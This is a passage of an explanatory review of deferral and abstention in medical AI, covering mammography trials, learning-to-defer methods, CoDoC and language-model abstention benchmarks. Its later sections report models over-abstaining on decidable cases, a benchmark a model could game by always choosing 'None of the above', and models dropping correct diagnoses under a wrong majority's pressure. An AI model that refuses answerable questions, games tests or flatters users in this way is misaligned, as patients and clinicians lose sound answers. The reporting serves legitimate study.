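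An experiment with wildlife photographs supports hiding the AI's prediction but not hiding the fact that it deferred. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether there was an animal in photographs that an AI had deferred on. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the AI, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. Perhaps they looked harder at photographs they expected to be difficult. Accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than a coin toss, when they saw an incorrect prediction and weren't told of the deferral. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which makes its predictions less useful than usual.

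Clinicians reacted less well to a deferral message. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and six with it. Some clinicians saw the AI's score for every disease. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few correct ones. The table covers only the decisions where the AI's score was marked for withholding.

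| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Before continuing, the clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the disease was present, yet many seem to have taken it to mean the disease was absent. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, although Jabbour and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory.

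A German radiologist who knows how the software works can infer that a scan without a "normal" tag is riskier than average. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 untagged scans, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 scans overall. Knowing this could change how radiologists read untagged scans. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that radiologists reading a list in which half the women had cancer caught 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. The original screening radiologists, who read the same scans among thousands of normal ones, had caught 61% and cleared 98%. Cancer was far less common among PRAIM's untagged scans than in that list, so any shift should be much smaller. It might even be useful if it makes radiologists look harder at the riskier scans.

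The absence of a warning is a second signal, and unlike the first, it is reassuring. A radiologist who calls a scan clear and gets no warning learns that the software didn't find it highly suspicious. This can't change the decision already made, but over months it could encourage faster, less careful reading. PRAIM wasn't designed to detect that. A trial could measure the effect of the first signal by hiding the "normal" tag until after the initial reading for a random half of scans, though the programme would no longer be able to sort the worklist by tag.

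### A score for every scan in Sweden

The AI software in the Swedish MASAI trial did not abstain when uncertain. It scored every scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score for every scan, along with marks on suspicious regions of the higher-scoring ones.

MASAI avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44.2% less reading work in the AI group.

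The trial also has the follow-up that PRAIM's 2025 report lacks. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a scan that led to no diagnosis. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval was just below 1.20, the trial's limit for showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

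AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening round. Some will have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have needed treatment. It is also unclear how many of PRAIM's extra cancers needed treatment, and its follow-up will also have to count the cancers in scans that the AI tagged "normal" and in scans where radiologists rejected its warning.

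## Deferring only when the clinician is likely to do better

Most of the systems described so far defer when the software is unsure. That helps only if the clinician is more likely to be right, and cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma but does badly on a form without pigment. An ordinary Unknown label would send every suspected case of that form to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, patients are better off with the program's uncertain answer. The program should also sometimes defer on a case it is fairly confident about, because the doctor knows that disease very well.

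Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", which replaces the fixed penalty for deferral in Chow's rule with one that varies by patient because it includes the clinician's chance of making a mistake. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the clinician is equally reliable on every case, so the extra work is worthwhile only when clinicians are better at some kinds of case than others.

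The researchers tested the idea on health-insurance records and court records, using a second program as a stand-in for the human decision-maker. In the insurance data, they made this stand-in unreliable for men by reversing 30% of its answers about them. The system learned to defer more often on women and less often on men. The best combinations of model and stand-in performed better than either alone, even though the stand-in was less accurate than the model.

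### A "defer" output that learns from an expert

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simple way to train such a system. They add one output, "defer", to an ordinary network, and the probabilities of all the outputs add up to 100%. The deep abstaining classifier has a similar extra output, but it learns only from its own errors. Here, each training case needs an expert's diagnosis as well as the true one. The loss is

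loss = −ln *p*(correct diagnosis) − [expert correct] × ln *p*(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose two patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist diagnosed one correctly but missed the other.

| Output: pneumonia / no pneumonia / defer | Loss if the expert was right | Loss if the expert missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 3.10 | 0.11 |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 1.60 | 0.80 |
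| 15% / 5% / 80% | 2.12 | 1.90 |

For the patient the radiologist missed, only probability given to "pneumonia" lowers the loss, so training pushes the network towards that answer. For the other patient, the loss is lowest when "pneumonia" and "defer" get 50% each.

Whether the radiologist will be right about a new patient isn't known in advance, so the network's outputs depend on what happened with similar patients. Take 100 patients with similar X-rays, 60 of whom have pneumonia. If the radiologist is right about 80 of them, the loss is lowest when the outputs for "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer" are in the ratio 60 : 40 : 80, or 33%, 22% and 44%. "Defer" is the largest, so the network defers. If the radiologist is right about only 50, the ratio is 60 : 40 : 50, and the network predicts "pneumonia", though this has only a 60% chance of being right. A system that required 70% confidence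 would have deferred for both groups.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss gives the rule with the fewest expected errors, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most likely diagnosis. This version treats all errors as equally bad, but they also give a general version that can weight errors differently.

Training the diagnoses and the deferral together also lets the network concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong. In one experiment, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of everyday object perfectly and guessed at the rest. With only 2,000 training photographs, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a system that used separate networks to estimate the classifier's confidence and the expert's.

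The medical evidence in their paper is weaker. They simulated a radiologist who was always right when a chest X-ray showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. Across five findings, joint training raised the best achievable ranking score by 0.016 to 0.043 compared with separate networks. This was an easy test because the devices are visible in the image, so the network could learn when the radiologist was more accurate. A real radiologist's strengths may not be tied to anything visible in the image.

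### Impossible probabilities

In the example with 80 correct readings, the network assigned "defer" a probability of 44%. Dividing this by the remaining 56% recovers the radiologist's 80% chance of being right. But the design doesn't keep "defer" below 50%, and at 60% the same calculation gives a 150% chance that the radiologist is right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such impossible values for 39.4% of the test images in an experiment with a simulated expert.

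The decision to defer may still be correct in these cases. But a hospital short of radiologists might want to defer only if the radiologist is at least ten percentage points more likely to be right, which requires a believable probability. Verma and Nalisnick instead train a separate yes-or-no output for each diagnosis and for "defer". The expert's predicted and actual accuracy differed by an average of 3.0 percentage points with their method, compared with 7.6 points with the original, even after they capped the impossible values at 100%. Their method was about as accurate as the original or better.

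In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) later showed that a softmax over the diagnoses and "defer" can yield valid probabilities. They traced the fault to the loss, which treats "defer" the same way as the diagnoses, and designed an asymmetric loss that corrects it.

### CoDoC leaves the diagnostic program alone

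Hospitals can rarely retrain a commercial diagnostic program, because regulators authorise a fixed version and the manufacturer owns the code. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google and DeepMind, avoids the problem by adding a second, much simpler program that sees only the first one's score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe the method, which works as follows:

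1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the diagnostic program's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true outcome from a biopsy or other follow-up. CoDoC doesn't need the images.
2. At each score, compare how often the program and the clinician were right, separately for people with and without the disease.
3. Mark the score ranges where the clinician did better overall.
4. For a new patient, defer if the score falls in one of those ranges. Otherwise, use the program's answer.

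Suppose the past cases include 200 women with cancer and 9,800 without, and the program answers "cancer" above a score of 0.5.

| Score | Program's answer | Cancers the clinician found | Healthy women the clinician flagged | Effect of deferring on sensitivity | Effect of deferring on specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | No cancer | 1 of 2 | 250 of 5,000 | +0.5 points | −2.6 points |
| 0.3–0.5 | No cancer | 7 of 10 | 40 of 500 | +3.5 points | −0.4 points |
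| 0.5–0.7 | Cancer | 17 of 20 | 60 of 300 | −1.5 points | +2.4 points |

If a percentage point of sensitivity counts as much as a percentage point of specificity, CoDoC should defer in the last two ranges but not in the first. A point of sensitivity here represents two women with cancer, and a point of specificity represents 98 women without it, so equal weights count one missed cancer as much as 49 false alarms. A hospital can change this weighting.

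Raw counts like these are unreliable when there are few cancers, and many different cut-offs can fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the distributions of scores before comparing them, which gives definite cut-offs between the scores where the program is likely to do better and those where the clinician is. Dvijotham and colleagues compared this method with a direct search for the best cut-offs, which they attribute to Leibig and colleagues. The results were nearly identical when there were plenty of past cases, but smoothing did better when there were few.

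CoDoC uses only the classifier's score, so it treats any two patients with the same score alike. It can't learn that a doctor is bad at recognising unpigmented melanoma unless those cases get distinctive scores. An unusual image with a very high or low score will also usually get an automatic answer.

### Mammograms in Britain and the United States

The British test used past mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. British women are screened every three years, so this period includes most cancers that appeared between rounds. This is a tougher standard than the German simulation's, which counted only cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

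| Setting | CoDoC with clinicians: sensitivity, specificity | Clinicians alone | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to two readers with arbitration | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| UK, deferring to the first reader | 64.4%, 96.5% | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| US community screening centre | 50.0%, 91.2% | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% |
| NYU Langone Health, New York | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% |

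The main reported result is that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with British double reading, at the same false-negative rate, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The workload figure matches the fall in average readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The 25% is harder to reproduce, because the specificities in the table imply that false positives fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, or by about a fifth. That would still spare roughly 200 women in the test an unnecessary recall.

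Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's time. Its specificity was slightly higher, at 96.5% against 96.1%. But its sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. They counted a sensitivity as "non-inferior" if it was within five percentage points of the comparison. That margin seems too generous for cancer screening, since it would allow about 20 more missed cancers in this group.

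The American community centre was a harder test because the diagnostic program had not trained on patients from there. The centre's radiologists also had three-dimensional images that the program lacked. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity, reduced recalls by about a quarter, and deferred to them on fewer than half of the cases. It had used 8,783 local examinations, including 139 with cancer, to learn when to defer.

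At NYU, with a different manufacturer's program, false positives fell by about 40%. However, the published counts suggest the test set had only about 30 women with cancer, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one. A cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Many of those biopsies presumably happened because a radiologist had recalled the woman, so the radiologists could hardly have missed many of the cancers counted.

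### Tuberculosis programs that gained nothing

Researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays from clinics in Dhaka, Bangladesh, to decide who needed a genetic sputum test for tuberculosis. The data covered 23,954 people, half for tuning CoDoC and half for testing it. The radiologists' own sensitivity was 89.4%, and their specificity was 62.4%.

| Program | Alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC |
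|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for programs 1 to 3, while sensitivity stayed about the same. It sent roughly a quarter to a third of cases to a radiologist. Programs 4 and 5 also gained specificity but lost a percentage point or more of sensitivity. Raising their cut-offs would probably have had much the same effect without any radiologists.

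Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better deferral rule could have helped. They allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and chose them using the test cases themselves, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. Even then, programs 4 and 5 barely improved, because there was almost no score range in which the radiologists were more reliable than these programs. A hospital could run the same check on its past cases before buying a deferral system. If ranges chosen using those same cases don't help, no rule based only on the score will, though a rule that also used the image might.

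### Replayed decisions and real readers

CoDoC's figures assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case will decide exactly as the original clinician did. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and note that it did not take place in real clinical settings. In PRAIM, working radiologists used a related system but still read every scan, so the study couldn't show what happens when they read only the deferred ones. In CoDoC's favour, its past decisions came from real clinicians, whereas much of the research on learning to defer uses invented clinicians.

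In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learning to defer on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. They describe this as the first such test on medical images, although CoDoC had already used real readings in a simpler design. The standard method of combining program and radiologist was no more accurate than the program alone. Both were right 92.0% of the time, and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Adding a third choice, in which the radiologist sees the program's output, raised accuracy to 97.5% with 38.2% of cases deferred.

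That gain is surprisingly large, given that radiologists with the program's help were right only 92.3% of the time. The system also did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding. With only that input, it must have made the same choice for every patient when assessing a given finding, such as always using the program for an enlarged heart. This could be a sensible policy, but it isn't deferral based on the individual patient. The result needs repeating on more than 324 images and with individual radiologists, since Sun and colleagues had to pool up to ten of them into one composite reader. They found a similar pattern in two larger datasets, but had to simulate the radiologists' performance with the program's help.

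### New, scarce and tired experts

A system that learns one radiologist's strengths may be wrong about another's. In the British data, CoDoC still improved the sensitivity, specificity or both of every reader it had not seen before. Its rule is simple enough to work for most readers, but a finer rule requires information about each one. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) describes a system that adapts to a new expert from a small set of that person's past decisions. It worked on skin-lesion images and helped most when the experts differed a lot. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the same problem when each expert has supplied very few examples.

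Other systems can choose among several experts. *DeferredSeg* (2026) sends different parts of a medical image to different experts for correction. It uses artificial outlines and clinicians' existing annotations in place of the experts' work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows both the available experts and their reliability to change over time, as they would on a hospital rota.

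Expert opinions are also expensive to collect. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training a small model on the cases an expert has labelled, then using it to predict where the expert would have erred on the rest. With expert labels for only 5,000 of 55,000 photographs, this gave a combined accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separate confidence estimates. CoDoC needs fewer labelled cases, and Dvijotham and Cemgil say that a few hundred are typically enough. The number needed depends on how common the disease is, because 300 ordinary screening mammograms would contain only about two cancers, too few to show where radiologists find cancers that the program misses.

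Even a familiar expert's accuracy can vary during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their system uses the time of day and whether the expert was right on recent deferred cases. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day and partly recovered after midday breaks. The average ranking score rose from 0.792 to 0.836. They exaggerated the swings in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real hospital should be smaller.

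A simpler version, with a separate "defer" output for each time slot, scored 0.837. In an experiment with photographs, removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. A timetable of when people tend to tire may therefore be enough in ordinary weeks. That would help in breast screening, where it can take years to learn whether a "no cancer" was right. Feedback mattered more when the simulated expert had a bad spell that a timetable couldn't predict. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could misuse a running record of each clinician's mistakes to monitor staff.

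### When deferral changes the expert

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that clinicians see, which may change how well they read them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed it. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38–48% of those with pneumothorax. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, about 12–16% of the deferred cases would have had the condition, four or five times the overall share.

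Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth", without telling them what mix to expect. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth likewise fell when they were the majority. Participants seem to have distrusted long runs of the same answer and switched when they shouldn't have.

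Radiologists may react differently, since they are used to long runs of normal scans. In the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, a list with many cancers led the radiologists to flag many more women, both with and without the disease. Either reaction undermines the central estimate in learning to defer, because the system predicts a clinician's accuracy from readings of an ordinary mix of cases and then sends that clinician a different mix.

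Retraining on decisions made after installation would help, but by then the clinician sees only the cases the system defers, so the hospital would stop learning how the clinician does on everything else. If the system rarely defers, there would be too little new data to show that a tired expert had recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally only to gather feedback. A hospital could send clinicians a small random sample of the cases the system would have answered itself, without saying which they are. This would take some reading time, but it would also catch some of the mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

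## Language models given the option "I don't know"

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of outputs, so a developer can add Unknown to the list or assign it when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead builds a reply piece by piece, computing at each step a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. It can reply "I don't know", but nothing in its design ensures that it does so when the evidence is weak.

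The simplest way to let a language model abstain is to list "I don't know" among the permitted answers in the prompt. A developer can also train the model on cases where it should abstain, or have a separate program check the model's probabilities and withhold any answer below a threshold. Thresholds suit multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. In free text, the probability of one diagnosis can be split among several wordings. If a model gives 40% to "heart attack", 35% to "myocardial infarction" and 25% to everything else, a 50% threshold withholds the answer, even though the first two mean the same thing and total 75%.

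### An "abstain" option on medical exams

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, offered the label in the prompt and measured the effect. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 1,000 questions from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection. Each question appears in four versions, either complete or missing a fact, and with or without an option to abstain. To make the incomplete versions, GPT-4.1-mini picked the fact whose removal would do most to prevent a solution and rewrote the question without it.

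The models date from 2024 and 2025. The table gives results on MedQA when the models answered directly, without solved examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, original question | Accuracy with the option to abstain | Abstained on complete questions | Abstained when the key fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 68.7% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
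| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 67.0% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.5% | 52.9% | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 48.9% |

Most models almost never abstained, even when the key fact was missing. Qwen2.5 7B abstained often but not very selectively. On complete questions, the option reduced its correct answers by 16 percentage points and its wrong answers by 22. If its other answers stayed the same, about 42% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 54% of its answers overall. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it abstained on 60% of complete questions.

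The prompt may have discouraged abstaining, because it stated that one option was correct and instructed the models to make their "best effort" to select it. The GPT models' abstention rates also look odd. They are exactly 0% in every condition, even for GPT-4.1-nano, which got most of its answers wrong in several of them. The paper doesn't discuss this, and the zeros could come from how the study recorded answers.

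For each question, Machcha and colleagues also computed a conformal prediction set, a set of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time, and took a larger set as a sign of more uncertainty. Their main finding is that offering the option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing the key fact did, while larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, for instance, abstention on incomplete questions went from 9% to 12%, 27%, 49% and then 21% as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

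Part of the increase in set size is mechanical, though. A model that knew nothing would need to include 90% of the options to meet the target, which is 4.5 of five options but 5.4 of six. The four most accurate models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o) also showed the opposite pattern in the direct-answer test on MedQA. Their sets all grew more when the fact was missing than when they had the extra option. GPT-4.1's average set went from 1.94 options to 2.65 without the fact, but only to 2.05 with the extra option. The stronger models' probabilities therefore reflected the missing fact even though their answers didn't change, which is a reason to use a threshold where the probabilities are available. Often they aren't, since OpenAI did not expose them for its reasoning models.

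With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3 8B's abstention rate rose from 13% to 29% on incomplete questions and fell from 8% to 6% on complete ones. The examples appear to help more than the paper's summary suggests, but the model may simply have copied how often "abstain" was the answer in them. It was the right answer to about a quarter of the examples available for incomplete questions and to none of those for complete questions.

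Annotators checked 49 of the incomplete questions. They judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 but could still answer the other 11 confidently, so a missing fact isn't always a good reason to abstain. The Qwen models in this check abstained on five of the 38 and two of the 11.

### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

An option to abstain can mean "none of the above" or "I don't know". "None of the above" is a judgement about the list that requires knowledge, and a doctor can choose it with confidence after recognising a disease that isn't among the options. "I don't know" describes the doctor's own knowledge. The sensible next step after "none of the above" is a wider list of diagnoses, while "I don't know" calls for more tests or a second opinion.

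Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested the two labels separately on 17 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2 from December 2025. They used MedQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions called MedMCQA, and difficult real cases from the journal *JAMA* that ask what the doctor should do next. In one test, the model had to find the right answer among three wrong ones. In another, "None of the above" replaced the right answer. A model choosing at random would score 25% on either. These are the results for the *JAMA* cases, without step-by-step reasoning:

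| Model | Chose the right answer when it was there | Chose "None of the above" when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| Average of all 17 | 52.5% | 26.0% |

Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two columns the "humility deficit" and argue that it grows with model size. They also say that GPT-5.2 abstained least of all the models, but in their own figures it abstained most on the *JAMA* cases. It also did far better than the older GPT-4o.

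The wording of the option had a large effect. When "I don't know" replaced "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose it only about 25% of the time, and it chose "I need assistance" about 20% of the time. Each of the three was the only alternative to a wrong answer, so a cautious system should have chosen them at similar rates. The model may have avoided "I don't know" because that reply is slightly false if it knows enough to rule out every option, but picking a treatment it could have ruled out is a worse reply.

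To separate the two meanings, the team then offered both labels alongside three wrong answers. In the prompt, the team told the models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were unsure. On average, the models chose a wrong answer in 71% of the *JAMA* cases and "I don't know" in 5%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on all three question sets.

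Merely including "I don't know" as an option increased wrong answers for some models but not others, though the paper's abstract states the increase as a general result. GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. With step-by-step reasoning, it fell by 6 points on the *JAMA* cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each set, and the team ran the models with some randomness, so shifts of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The evidence that models hardly use the label is much stronger than the evidence that including it does harm.

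The test is also easy to game. It offered "None of the above" only when the right answer was missing, so a model that chose it whenever it appeared would score 100% on abstention and lose no accuracy. Something like this may explain why Llama 3.1 8B chose "None of the above" more often than GPT-5.2 on MedQA questions with three wrong answers (78% against 74%), even though it was less accurate when the right answer was present (62% against 92%). A fairer test would include "None of the above" in every question and count how often a model picks it over a correct answer.

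Griot and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an earlier benchmark, MetaMedQA, in their 2025 paper *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. Metacognition here means awareness of what one knows. Guo and colleagues count MetaMedQA among the tests that physicians have carefully checked and annotated, and object that such tests are hard to scale up. Their own method can automatically turn any multiple-choice set into an abstention test, but nobody checks whether one of the remaining "wrong" answers is a reasonable second choice.

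### When the missing item can't change the verdict

Tests that reward abstaining whenever information is missing can teach models to abstain unnecessarily. A doctor often has enough information to decide without having all of it. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction using 16 clinical scores, which are checklists that add up points and compare the total with a threshold. It is therefore always possible to work out whether a missing item could change the result.

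The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, gives 0 to 2 points for each of five signs, and a total of 7 or more counts as normal. One of the test cases describes a baby but leaves out muscle tone:

| Sign | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Pink all over | 2 |
| Heart rate | 110 beats a minute | 2 |
| Reflexes | Crying vigorously | 2 |
| Breathing | Irregular | 1 |
| Muscle tone | Not recorded | 0, 1 or 2 |

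The four known signs add up to 7, so the baby's full score is between 7 and 9, which is normal whatever the muscle tone. GPT-5.2 scored those four signs correctly and identified the fifth as missing, but it over-abstained by answering "Unable to determine". That answer would have been right if the heart rate had been 90, worth 1 point, because the total would then have been between 6 and 8.

The general rule is to compute the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow. The case is decidable only if both fall on the same side of the threshold.

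Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases and tested eight models on them, using only the scores that each model could explain correctly. Nearly every answer was right when the information was complete. The table shows accuracy on the incomplete cases with a basic prompt and with a cautious one. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to abstain if unsure, and said the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for the model's mistakes.

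| Model | Decidable cases, basic prompt | Decidable cases, cautious prompt | Undecidable cases, basic prompt | Undecidable cases, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

Over-commitment was the bigger problem. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite verdict in 25 of the 28 cases where none was possible, a much worse result than the older GPT-4o's. Asking the models to check their own answers in a separate session didn't help.

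The cautious prompt improved all eight models on undecidable cases, and six of them did no worse on decidable ones. These results are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that reducing premature verdicts "inevitably" increases unnecessary abstention. Each percentage is based on only 21 to 32 cases, so small losses could have gone unnoticed, but Llama 4 Maverick's large loss was clearly the exception.

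When the models reasoned step by step, 102 of their 125 errors came from filling in a missing item with a plausible value. In one case, four of the eight items in a severity score were missing for a man with acute pancreatitis. The known items earned no points, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4, and a score of 3 or more means severe. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that three or more abnormal results were unlikely and answered that the pancreatitis was not severe.

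Watanabe and colleagues require the verdict to hold for every possible value of a missing item, however improbable. This standard is right here, because the question was whether the patient met the score's definition and the tests for severe pancreatitis are ordinary blood tests. It is stricter than doctors need for many decisions. Under Chow's rule, a doctor should accept a small chance of being wrong if finding out would be a greater burden than the risk. Doctors also tend to leave normal findings out of their notes, so a missing item often does mean a normal one.

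For clinical scores, there is little reason to leave the last step to a language model. The model could extract the known items from the notes, and ordinary code could calculate the lowest and highest possible totals. COMPOSER-LLM divides the work similarly. Its language model looks for symptoms, and a formula ranks the diagnoses. But most diagnoses have no such formula, so the model has to judge whether the missing information matters.

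### Abstaining in a conversation

A patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot doesn't supply a list of possible answers, as an exam question does. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented 1,035 cases to seven models over several turns of conversation and asked for a diagnosis at the end. The models' average accuracy was 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without them. The 57.0% may be too high, because another language model judged many of the free-text answers, and two doctors who reviewed a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. Results from multiple-choice tests of abstention may therefore not carry over to conversations, where models make more mistakes and have more reason to abstain.

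In the next part of the study, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to abstain. After the model gave its diagnosis, the user passed on a wrong one and asked the model to reconsider. The wrong diagnosis came either from experienced clinicians or from neighbours with no medical training. The user added no new findings, so a correct diagnosis was as well supported as before.

| Model | Correct diagnoses that became wrong, clinicians' advice | Correct diagnoses that became abstentions, clinicians' advice | Correct diagnoses that became wrong, neighbours' advice |
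|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 30.9% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Med42-70B | 33.1% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

The percentages are shares of all the cases. Every model switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one more often than it abstained, and most of the new diagnoses were the ones the clinicians had suggested (88% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for MedGemma-27B). MedGemma and Med42, which are specialised for medicine, adopted the clinicians' suggestions more often than the general models did.

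Some deference to experienced clinicians is sensible because in practice they are often right. If several doctors favour a different disease from the one a model has diagnosed, that is a good reason to lower the model's confidence. The model could then reasonably abstain and recommend that someone review the case, but replacing its diagnosis is much harder to defend.

The models did abstain more when clinicians disagreed. In another experiment, the user described the opinions of five clinicians, some backing the correct diagnosis and the rest the wrong one. Six of the seven models abstained most when two of the five backed the correct diagnosis, and least when four did. Abstention in these conversations depended on the clinicians' reported opinions as well as on the evidence about the patient. A hospital that used the abstention rate to find difficult cases would partly be finding cases its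 doctors had disagreed about, which may be useful to find but aren't necessarily difficult.

The study used GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, and the other six models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. A 50-case trial tested a stronger model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Its accuracy rose from 62% to 96% as the number of clinicians supporting the correct diagnosis grew from one to four, so it too was influenced by an incorrect majority.

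In all these tests, each case ends when the model abstains, but a chatbot could instead ask for the information it lacks. Fang and colleagues mention two research systems that take a further step. When MediQ defers, it asks the patient more questions. KnowGuard, from Dang and colleagues, looks for external evidence before deciding whether to answer or abstain. Questions to the patient help more when the evidence is insufficient than when it is ambiguous, and some audits of patient records use separate verdicts for the two situations.

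### How to score an abstention

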